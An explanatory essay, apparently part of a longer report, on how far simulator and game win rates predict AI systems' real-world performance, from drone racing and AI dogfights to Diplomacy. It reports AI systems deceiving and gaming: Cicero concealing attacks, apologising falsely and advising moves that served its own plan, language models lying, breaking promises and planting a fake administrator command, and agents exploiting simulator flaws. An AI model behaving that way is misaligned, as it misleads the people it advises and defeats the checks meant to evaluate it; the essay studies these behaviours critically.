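Later drones also raced without motion capture, which measures a drone's exact position. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with motion capture and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers banned motion capture and didn't let teams measure the track precisely. The winning team, described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), relied heavily on randomisation, varying most of the simulated drone's properties by 40% or 50%. AIs trained with less variation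 flew faster but were less reliable.

The team's drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best time in those rounds was 16.59 seconds, and the best time by any rival was 19.14 seconds. None of its human opponents finished their heat against it, though the drone didn't finish the final either.

Bahnam and colleagues also ran each version of the AI 100 times in randomised simulations and compared the results with real flights. Average simulated completion times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crash rates less well. Some of the real crashes happened because the drone misjudged its position from camera images, an error the simulator didn't properly model. A simulator that accurately predicts a system's speed can therefore be much less accurate about how often it fails.

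A human pilot won the next championship final, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. He often let the AI take an early lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the AI drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover, though human pilots often can. A researcher on the losing team said unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and air disturbed by a nearby drone could make theirs lose control. The team had trained for such disturbances, but she said some problems appear only in a real race.

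In all three cases, other drones caused much of the trouble. The AI that won in April 2025 came only third in a race between four AI drones, because it had no way of avoiding the others and flew into one. The physics of a single drone on a known track is about as easy to simulate as any real task, but a strategic adviser would face an opponent in every decision.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real jet

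The 5–0 dogfight mentioned earlier took place in August 2020 at the AlphaDogfight trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that an AI from the company Heron Systems beat one of the US Air Force's top F-16 pilots in every round.

The simulator modelled the aerodynamics of an F-16 in detail, but it also gave each AI its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, without any sensor error. Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built the AI that came second, describe these rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). A commentator quoted by Aviation Today (2020) pointed out that such perfect information is never available in a real battle.

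The guns didn't fire simulated bullets either. A plane damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the opponent lost health at this rate:

damage per second = (3,000 − d)/2,500

The rate was 0.5 at 1,750 feet and rose to 1 at 500 feet, so getting close was an advantage. Heron's AI flew straight at its opponents while firing, then veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the AI sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The score rewarded a risk that few air forces would accept, because a real collision can kill both pilots, while a simulated one only loses a game.

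Pope and colleagues' AI also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons school 5–0, but it finished behind Heron's in the tournament. Both AIs had perfect scores against human experts, so those scores couldn't show which AI was better.

DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI can fly while safety pilots sit ready to take over. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major problems but saw "some differences" from the simulated results.

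Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Some of its wins might therefore have involved turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The developers had to make several changes, including adding structural limits, before the AI could dogfight a real plane.

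Test pilots found another problem in the air. The AI approached too aggressively when lining up a gun shot, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, one of the companies involved. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the AI's training, and its flying became safer and more precise. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that, altogether, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

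In 2023 the X-62A flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and human-piloted F-16s. The planes came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the safety pilots never had to take over. Hefron wouldn't say who won, because the results were classified. The flights showed that the AI could fly a real dogfight safely, but there is no public win rate from real flights to compare with the 5–0 result.

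The tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A still lacked real sensors and uncooperative opponents. In the Have Remy project, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force's test pilot school then trained an AI to dodge missiles, using simplified and randomised simulations. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes Lockheed's claim of "robust sim-to-real transfer" in more than 100 test points. The jet and its manoeuvres were real, but the missile warning was simulated (Defense One, 2026). The tests are therefore better evidence that the AI could carry out its manoeuvres than that those manoeuvres would defeat a missile.

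In August 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an AI had carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights against a real T-38 jet, using a real sensor to track it. Relying on a sensor meant the AI no longer had perfect information about the other plane, which had been one of its biggest advantages in the 2020 simulator. But the 27 successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there were and how hard the T-38's pilot was trying to escape.

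### Measuring whether a simulator predicts

Swift and the X-62A show that a system trained in a simulator can also succeed in the real world. Someone choosing between several systems also needs to know whether the best one in the simulator is likely to be the best in reality. Researchers can find out by testing the same systems in both settings and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means a straight-line fit to the simulated scores doesn't help predict the real ones.

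The correlation also determines how much of a system's lead is likely to survive. If scores follow the usual bell curve and r is the correlation, then

expected real score = r × simulated score

where both scores count standard deviations above or below the average system. For two systems picked at random, the chance that the better one in the simulator is also better in reality is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

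| Correlation | Expected real score of a system 2 standard deviations above average in the simulator | Chance that the better of two simulated systems is better in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 80% |

If performance in the simulator and in the real world have a correlation of 0.2, a system that is outstanding in the simulator is likely to be only slightly above average in reality. This drop is in addition to the one caused by the optimizer's curse, described earlier.

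A system can perform worse in reality than in the simulator even when the correlation between simulated and real win rates is high. If every system won half as often in reality, the correlation would be 1, but a system that won 90% of its simulated battles would win only 45% of its real ones. A high correlation is enough for choosing between advisers, but someone deciding whether to trust any of them also needs to know how much their win rates fall outside the simulator.

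Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured the correlation between simulated and real performance for robots that find their way across a room. They scanned a real room with obstacles and built a copy of it in Habitat, a simulator used for an AI competition in 2019. They then tested nine AI agents on the same routes in both rooms, for 810 runs in all. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute.

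With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every agent reached its goal nearly every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. Likewise, if five AI systems all win nearly every game in a wargame, we can't tell from their win rates which would be best in a harder setting.

Another score, which rewards short routes, had a better correlation, at 0.60. Even so, the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. One agent scored 0.69 in the simulator and 0.44 in the real room, while another scored 0.64 in the simulator and 0.59 in the real room.

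Much of the problem came from a flaw in the simulator. When a simulated robot bumped into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Agents learned to use this to take shortcuts, sometimes along routes that effectively passed through obstacles. The shortcuts failed on the real robot, which stopped when it hit something.

Kadian and colleagues turned the sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best settings raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.84 and for the route score from 0.60 to 0.88. They also cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from nine to five. These settings included no random movement error, even though real robots never move perfectly. The researchers suspect that their model of the errors was wrong. Adding inaccurate detail to a simulator can therefore make its predictions worse.

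These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine agents. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The second is also probably too high, because it is the best of 22 combinations of settings, scored on the same nine agents in the same room. Testing new agents in a different room would give a fairer estimate. The sliding flaw is convincing evidence even without the correlations, because the researchers could see how the agents exploited it and why the trick failed on a real robot.

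Later robot studies support the idea that a simulator has to match the task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared vision systems for robots on four real tasks. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.48 with the real results, so systems that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse in reality. In simulations built to closely match the real set-ups, the correlation was 0.90.

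*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of common robot-arm experiments. The simulations matched the camera images and the arm's movements closely without copying every detail of the real laboratory, and performance in them correlated strongly with real performance. The paper also used a measure that accounts for the size of each ranking mistake. Ranking a system that really succeeds 75% of the time above one that succeeds 80% of the time counts as an error of 5 points, while ranking a 30% system above the 80% one counts as 50. The measure takes the worst such error for each system and averages them. This suits the choice of an adviser, since confusing two nearly equal systems does little harm.

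Google's Gemini Robotics team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, replaced the hand-built simulator with an AI that generates video. Checked against more than 1,600 real trials, the AI predicted the relative performance of eight versions of the team's robot-control system well. Such a simulator may make it cheaper to test robots in unusual situations, but developers still need real trials to know when its predictions are reliable.

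These researchers could all have the same robot repeatedly cross a room or pick up the same object, but nobody can run nine AI advisers through the same real war. Military organisations could calculate how well simulator results correlate with results from live exercises, though exercises also have artificial rules, as Millennium Challenge showed.

### EURISKO and the Traveller fleets

The wall-sliding robots are a recent example of an old problem. In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called EURISKO to enter a national tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of warships with an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, following a long, complicated rulebook. EURISKO designed fleets, tested them in simulated battles and used the results to change its own design rules. Lenat reviewed the results and steered the program away from unpromising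 ideas.

The winning fleet had many slow ships with large numbers of small weapons, while most human players had chosen fewer, bigger ships. For the 1982 tournament, the organisers changed the rules to reward a fleet's agility. EURISKO won again after finding that a fleet could stay agile by destroying its own damaged ships, which would otherwise slow it down. The organisers said they would stop holding the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, so he withdrew.

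EURISKO didn't cheat, and its two victories under different rules are good evidence that Lenat and his program were very good at finding what the rulebook allowed, but they are not evidence about how to build a navy. The victory condition didn't penalize players for blowing up their own ships and crews, though the rulebook's designers presumably didn't mean to recommend this to admirals. Changing the rules removed one strange strategy but left room for another, much as each repair to KataGo left room for another attack.

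Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. He recognised good ideas among the program's results, and he could have rejected any that made no sense outside the game. A staff using an AI planner could do the same if it can see the reasoning behind a plan and has time to question it.

### When past prices are the simulator

Investors test trading algorithms in a simulator called a backtest, which calculates how much money an algorithm would have made on past prices. Those prices are real, which gives a backtest a big advantage over a wargame. If inaccurate modelling were the only reason for the sim-to-real gap, backtests should predict later returns fairly well.

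*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 888 algorithms that people had written on Quantopian, an online trading platform. It compared each algorithm's original backtest with at least six months of results on market data from after its author had finished it. The measures included the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above a safe rate by how much its returns vary.

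The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which means a correlation of less than 0.16 (0.16² is about 0.025). By the formula above, an algorithm two standard deviations above average in its backtest should be less than a third of a standard deviation above average afterwards.

The researchers found evidence that repeated testing was part of the cause. The more backtests an author had run while developing an algorithm, the bigger the gap between its backtest results and its later performance. Each new backtest gives the author another chance to fit the algorithm to chance patterns in past prices that won't recur. An AI that plays millions of games in one simulator has far more opportunities to fit its strategy to that simulator's quirks.

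Luck probably explains much of the rest. Six months is a short time in financial markets, so even a good algorithm could easily have a bad half-year, which would lower the correlation. A longer record might have shown a stronger link. Trading also changes markets, because a pattern tends to become less profitable as more investors exploit it.

The size of an algorithm's ups and downs in the backtest, and whether it hedged, helped to predict its later performance more than its returns did. When the researchers trained a machine-learning model on many backtest features at once, it explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms outside its training data, a correlation of about 0.41. For wargames, this suggests recording how much a system's results vary and how heavy its worst losses are, as well as how often it wins.

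### Why simulated people are harder

Fifty seconds of flight data were enough to correct Swift's simulator because the drone obeyed the same physics on its next flight. A crisis simulator is harder to correct this way because governments rarely face serious crises, and each crisis has different leaders, weapons and stakes. Leaders can also change their behaviour if they learn what an opponent expects of them.

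Errors in predicting people's decisions also build up. If a simulator predicts each enemy decision correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A drone's errors build up less because its camera gives it new information many times a second. An adviser can also update its recommendations as events unfold, but a government may already have sent its fleet or issued an ultimatum based on the first prediction.

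AI language models may be able to simulate people, since they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared two such models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 107 national security experts, who played 21 teams in a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams advised the president on when US ships could open fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese sailors, and the teams had to recommend a response. Each language model played the same game 80 times for each version of the instructions, writing a discussion between six imaginary players and then choosing the team's actions.

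The models' choices only partly resembled the humans'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4, the more capable model, matched them on only eight. These matches are weak evidence of similarity, because 21 human teams are too few to reveal small differences. The models also differed from the humans on important choices. For example, GPT-3.5 was more willing to let the AI weapon fire automatically.

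The simulated discussions were much less like human ones. The imaginary players rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they had to argue, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did. A planner would therefore have learned very little from these models about how a particularly cautious or reckless government would respond.

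When the models wrote longer discussions before deciding, the aggressiveness of their choices moved closer to the human level, but they chose too many actions. Tuning a robot simulator involves similar trade-offs, but Kadian and colleagues could check their settings against a real room, while Lamparth and colleagues could check theirs only against people playing a game. Experts playing a game know that nobody will die, and few of them have ever advised a president in a real crisis. Even a model that imitated them perfectly might therefore fail to predict what real leaders would do.

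Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would probably write better discussions, but Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models will solve the problem. She focuses mainly on matrix games, in which players propose actions and argue about whether they would work. She thinks people's grudges, friendships and poor memories make a game more like real decision-making, whereas a language model has no personal history with the other players and knows far more than any official could remember. She also worries that a model might break the rules to win, or fail to keep a secret.

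Some of these objections are easier to meet than others. An organiser can give a model only the papers that a minister would have read, though the model will still have what it learned in training. Giving it a realistic grudge is harder, and checking that the grudge affects its decisions as it would a person's is harder still. Cohen gives reasons for doubt but reports no experiment, so her prediction that models may never replace human players goes further than her evidence.

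Other research is more favourable to the models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they repeated the survey two weeks later. This is much better than the result Lamparth and colleagues got from short descriptions of their players, and it suggests that models can reflect differences between people when they have enough information about them.

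In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on the results of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the structure of the task itself.

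This remedy, collecting data on real behaviour and using them to correct the system, also worked for Swift. It works when data are plentiful, as they are for survey answers and small laboratory gambles. But no government can interview an enemy leader for two hours, let alone watch him make thousands of decisions about whether to go to war. Language models may therefore become good at simulating the public's reaction to a crisis well before anyone can show that they predict the choices of the few people who decide its outcome.

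## Does winning show that a system can handle deception?

Winning shows that a system can handle the deception in its game, which may be only a small part of the deception a government or company faces. A strong poker program has to bluff well. But Cicero, Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy, had no lie detector and won most of its games, mainly through better moves. Other systems have won by breaking promises in games that ended before this could hurt them much.

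Deception takes several forms. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand is hiding information in a way the rules allow and everyone expects. A player who promises to help an ally and then attacks him is lying to a partner. One side can also deceive the other about what contest they are in. A government might open peace talks only to gain time to mobilise, or a company might discuss a merger only to see a rival's accounts. The other side could negotiate skilfully and still lose, because its opponent never intended to make a deal.

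### Why good players bluff at random

Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and Ann is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one. Ben's hand beats her weak hand and loses to her strong one. Ann can bet $100 or check. If she checks, they compare cards. If she bets, Ben can call by matching her $100, or fold and give up the pot.

If Ann never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets. She wins $100 with her strong hands and nothing with her weak ones, or $50 on average. If she bets every time, Ben can call every time. She wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, which also averages $50.

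Ann does better if Ben gains nothing by calling. When a share q of her bets are bluffs, a call earns him on average

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100

This is zero when q is one third. Ann always bets her strong hands, so she should bluff with half of her weak ones. She then averages $75 whatever Ben does.

The bluffs also have to be unpredictable. Suppose Ann bluffed with every weak hand in odd-numbered rounds and never in even-numbered ones. She would bluff just as often overall, but once Ben noticed, he would always call in odd rounds and always fold in even ones, and her average would drop to $50. If she tosses a coin for each weak hand instead, Ben can know her strategy and still not profit from it.

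The poker program Libratus came close to showing that it could handle deception when it beat professional players in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, one of its creators, as saying that at the end of each day the researchers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held. Players normally see perhaps a third of the hands that reach the end, but the professionals lost even with this extra information.

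Libratus also surprised them by sometimes betting around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Ann's game suggests why this can work. If she bet $10,000, she could bluff with 99% of her weak hands, because Ben should call only 1% of the time. She would average $99.50. In real poker such a bet is riskier, since she could rarely be sure her strong hand was the best.

Self-play is well suited to learning this kind of deception. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that, with enough computing power, some self-play methods will find a strategy that nobody can beat on average in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A high win rate in poker or Stratego is therefore good evidence of skill at bluffing. In Stratego, for example, Ataraxos beat a champion while hiding its pieces.

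That guarantee no longer holds when players need allies. One self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, because it had not learned how potential allies expected it to behave.

### How Cicero negotiated

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. An army usually needs another unit's support to push out an equal force, so players need help from their rivals.

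Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversations so far, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to fit them. It then filtered out messages that made no sense, contradicted its plan or would hurt its chances. In 2022 it played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who didn't know an AI was playing. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

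Cicero predicted a player's moves from both what the player had said and whether the player would gain by doing something else. It had no component that judged whether a message was a lie. In one example, Cicero refused to leave two territories empty in return for an English withdrawal, because it would have been too exposed if England attacked. This is a sensible defence that works without identifying the liar, but a foreign minister would often want to know which of her allies was lying.

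People disagree about how honest Cicero was. Bakhtin and colleagues designed its messages to match its planned moves, and called it "largely honest and helpful". Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* that it went silent when it planned to attack someone. An honest message would have given the plan away, so a filter rejected every candidate message. After a move that annoyed a partner, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the partner's message in time. This worked surprisingly well unless Cicero repeated it with the same player.

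*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes Cicero as deceptive because it concealed hostile plans, whatever its designers intended. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) goes further, describing premeditated betrayals in which Cicero promised to support allies while planning to attack them. The false apology alone shows that Cicero could mislead people without its designers intending it.

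### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's success came from its tactics or its communication. They first ran 180 games, each with seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Those three sent either ordinary language, messages only about moves, or random messages from old human games.

Talking made very little difference. Players had about 0.2 more supply centres with the best form of communication than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), and 2.8 more when playing as France instead of Russia. Copies of the same program may need to talk less than strangers do because they already play alike, so we can't tell from this experiment how much Cicero's messages helped against humans.

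Cicero then played 24 games with two to four humans in each, and won 20. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The Wilson interval for its win rate is 64% to 93%, which is above its 59% share of the seats. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than the humans on average with every power, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

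To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before players began talking. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they hadn't originally planned. Human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed were lies.

| Messages sent to human players | From Cicero | From other humans |
|---|---|---|
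| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive as a human. People suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected humans, though it broke commitments half as often. The commitment figures are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and the software could not detect hostile plans that Cicero left out of its messages.

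The humans lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other, but Cicero still won. Its opponents were no better at spotting lies. Humans sent each other 45 messages that they marked as lies, and the recipients detected five. A system can win at Diplomacy, a game famous for betrayal, without being good at persuading people or recognising when they lie.

Cicero's tactical knowledge can nevertheless help to catch liars. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used its estimates of each player's prospects to look for offers that were too good to be true. For each proposal, they calculated three things:

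- how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender kept the promise;
- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it;
- how much the sender would gain from the betrayal.

They combined these numbers with the wording of the message to build a lie detector, then tested it on 1,000 messages between humans, 80 of which were lies. The detector caught only 19 of the lies but wrongly flagged just one honest message. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 44 lies but also flagged 412 honest messages. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random. Newer models would probably do better.

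The detector missed most lies that didn't mention a specific move, such as a false declaration of friendship. It also depends on knowing what everyone wants, which in Diplomacy is supply centres. If a government is negotiating only to gain time, a detector built on the assumption that it wants a settlement will miscalculate what the government would gain from a betrayal.

### Language models that lie

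In June 2025, the media company Every ran a Diplomacy contest between 18 language models. The headline finding in Every's *AI Diplomacy* was that the best performers had learned to lie and betray. According to the makers' summary on Product Hunt, OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when losing.

A more controlled study by some of the same people gives reason to doubt that lying won the games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Scores depended on survival, territory and how quickly a model won. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and both scores had a margin of error of more than 3 points.

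When the researchers banned all talking, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be luck, to 3.1 points. If o3 had been winning mainly through lies, the ban should have hurt it. The researchers suspect that good relationships had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Lying might have helped o3 more against other opponents.

Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to check whether four models, not including o3, kept their promises. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Some of these were probably mistakes rather than deliberate betrayals. The models broke about two thirds to three quarters of their promises to support another player's unit, and they often got support orders wrong.

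*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about whether deception helps players win. It tested six language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2, in a four-player conquest game of the same name, based on Risk. The researchers judged whether a message was deceptive by comparing it with the model's private reasoning. On average, the models sent at least one deceptive message in 20% of their negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, did so in 31%, although it kept 78% of its agreements, compared with 65% for human players.

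The researchers then changed the models' instructions and replayed 162 starting positions:

| Instructions | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% |
| Deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Standard | 22.2% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Ask for more support | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Encouraging deception raised the win rate by about 10 points, but bargaining harder raised it by almost as much. The difference is about three games in 162, which could easily be luck. A government that chose by win rate alone would pick the deceptive system, but gain little or nothing over a system that bargained hard without being told to lie.

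Negotiation mattered much more here than it did for Cicero because the designers had kept the tactics simple. So how much a win rate reveals about a system's diplomacy depends heavily on the game, and a good way to find out is to replay the game without letting the players talk.

Counting lies is harder when a system leaves something out. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two language models, the models announced 41% of their tank production but only about 14% of their missile silos. The difference suggests concealment but doesn't establish it, because the models also announced 48% of their missile launches, and a model may leave something out of a message for other reasons.

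Duffy and colleagues also set up a position in which all six other powers treated Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The largest changes came from a trick that goes beyond the normal game, a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey Turkey, which worked 31% of the time.

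That command deceived the recipients about the rules. All six were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and stronger models might not fall for it. But ordinary Diplomacy scores wouldn't reveal the weakness, because opponents don't normally impersonate the referee. Someone choosing an adviser for real negotiations would have to test for it separately.

### When the game ends before the consequences

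Suppose that breaking a promise gains a player 5 points now but loses them 1 point in every later round because others stop cooperating. With three rounds left after this one, the betrayal gains 2 points overall. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the player can expect nine more (0.9/0.1), and the same betrayal loses 4 points on average.

A state may deal with the same allies for decades, and its other allies will notice how it treats them. A company still needs suppliers and customers after the current deal. A system that has learned to win games with a known end may therefore recommend betrayals that would badly hurt a real state or company.

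In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), AI agents played Diplomacy and could agree on contracts about their next moves. When nobody punished cheating, agents that broke contracts whenever it looked advantageous won two to three times as often as agents that kept them.

The researchers then made the other agents retaliate after a broken contract by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When most players did this, the cheats won less often than the honest agents.

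Finally, the researchers tuned a cheating agent to play against six agents that retaliated. It kept its contracts until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to hit back. It honoured 99.8% of its contracts. When it cheated, it waited until turn 82 of about 101, on average, and it won 53% of those games. Its overall win rate was only 1.7% higher than the other agents', so retaliation had removed nearly all the benefit of cheating. But an ally could not tell from its win rate or its record of keeping promises that it was waiting until betrayal was safe.

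Some language models also take into account when a game will end. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes an experiment in which Gemini models almost always mentioned the number of remaining rounds in explaining their choices, and acted more selfishly when few were left. OpenAI's models were much less likely to betray a partner near the end. In a short game, this loyalty would tend to lower their scores, though many people would want an adviser to show it towards an ally.

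Playing repeatedly doesn't always make models honest. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models play six simple games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. When all five players were copies of the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Where the rates were highest, the models had usually already included the false announcement in their private plans.

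In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. In another game, where one player must volunteer to take a loss for everyone, GPT-5.2 became less honest over time. Llama 4 Maverick also broke almost all its announcements in the restaurant game. It announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off, so counting false statements isn't enough to tell who was harmed.

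Reputations can form when models remember earlier games. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five language models played 188 games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Players with good reputations got onto teams 46% more often. The models also sometimes described the same player as "straightforward" in a good role and "subtle" in an evil one. If a tournament wipes the players' memories between games, its win rates can't reflect how a bad reputation would hurt a player in later games.

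Deception is sometimes the right advice. Armies routinely mislead their enemies about where they will attack, and an enemy's trust may be worth little. But a victory gained by fooling an enemy adds as much to a win rate as one gained by betraying a friend.

### Honesty towards the person it advises

A system may be more or less honest with its user than with its opponents. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and mostly dishonest in another, so it would be risky to infer how honest a system is with its user from how it treats an opponent. In most of these games the system had nobody to advise, so its win rate contains no information about its honesty towards a user.

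The closest evidence comes from *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that used Cicero as an adviser and showed its suggested moves and messages to 41 players over 12 games. Cicero sometimes recommended moves that would seem hostile to a power the player wanted as an ally. The researchers suspect that this advice served Cicero's own plans better than the player's. Cicero didn't explain the larger plan behind its suggestions, so players couldn't easily tell whose aims they served.

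The adviser also suggested deceiving others. In one game, a player who had taken Warsaw from Russia had to answer a Russian complaint about the attack, and the adviser proposed feigning ignorance. The player ignored this, asked Turkey for support instead, and held the city. Novices accepted 6.3% of the suggested messages, and experienced players accepted 3.4%.

Gu and colleagues didn't test whether Cicero's advice misled players about their position or the reasons behind it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the system's messages to its user with its calculations, including in cases where the truth would make the user less likely to follow its plan.

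## What happens to political limits and civilians when a system plays to win?

Choosing plans or AI systems by win rate sacrifices anything the victory condition leaves out whenever that makes winning even slightly more likely. In a war, the victory condition may leave out keeping the conflict small and civilians alive. Designers can add these aims to the score, but then someone has to decide how much each is worth, and the simulator has to estimate harms that it may represent badly or not at all.

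### What one number leaves out

A government at war usually wants to win, keep other countries out of the fighting, spare civilians and hold its alliances together. A victory condition reduces all these aims to a single yes or no for each game.

Suppose a staff simulates two plans 100 times each:

| Plan | Runs won | Runs in which the war spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 62 | 2 |

Plan A has the higher win rate. To include the risk of a wider war, let a victory be worth 1 and a wider war cost c:

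value of A = 0.70 − 0.10c

value of B = 0.62 − 0.02c

The two values are equal when c = 1, so plan B is better if the harm from a wider war exceeds the value of one victory. If the harm is five times that value, plan A is worth 0.20 and plan B 0.52. A government fighting over a few islands could easily rate the harm even higher.

Plan A would still come first with a perfect simulator and a million runs of each plan, because ranking by win rate sets c to zero. A plan that won 71 runs in 100 and widened the war in every one of them would then rank above both A and B. A staff comparing three plans would probably notice the widening. A program that searches millions of plans for the highest win rate will pick such a plan if no other plan wins more often.

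### Nuclear crises played by language models

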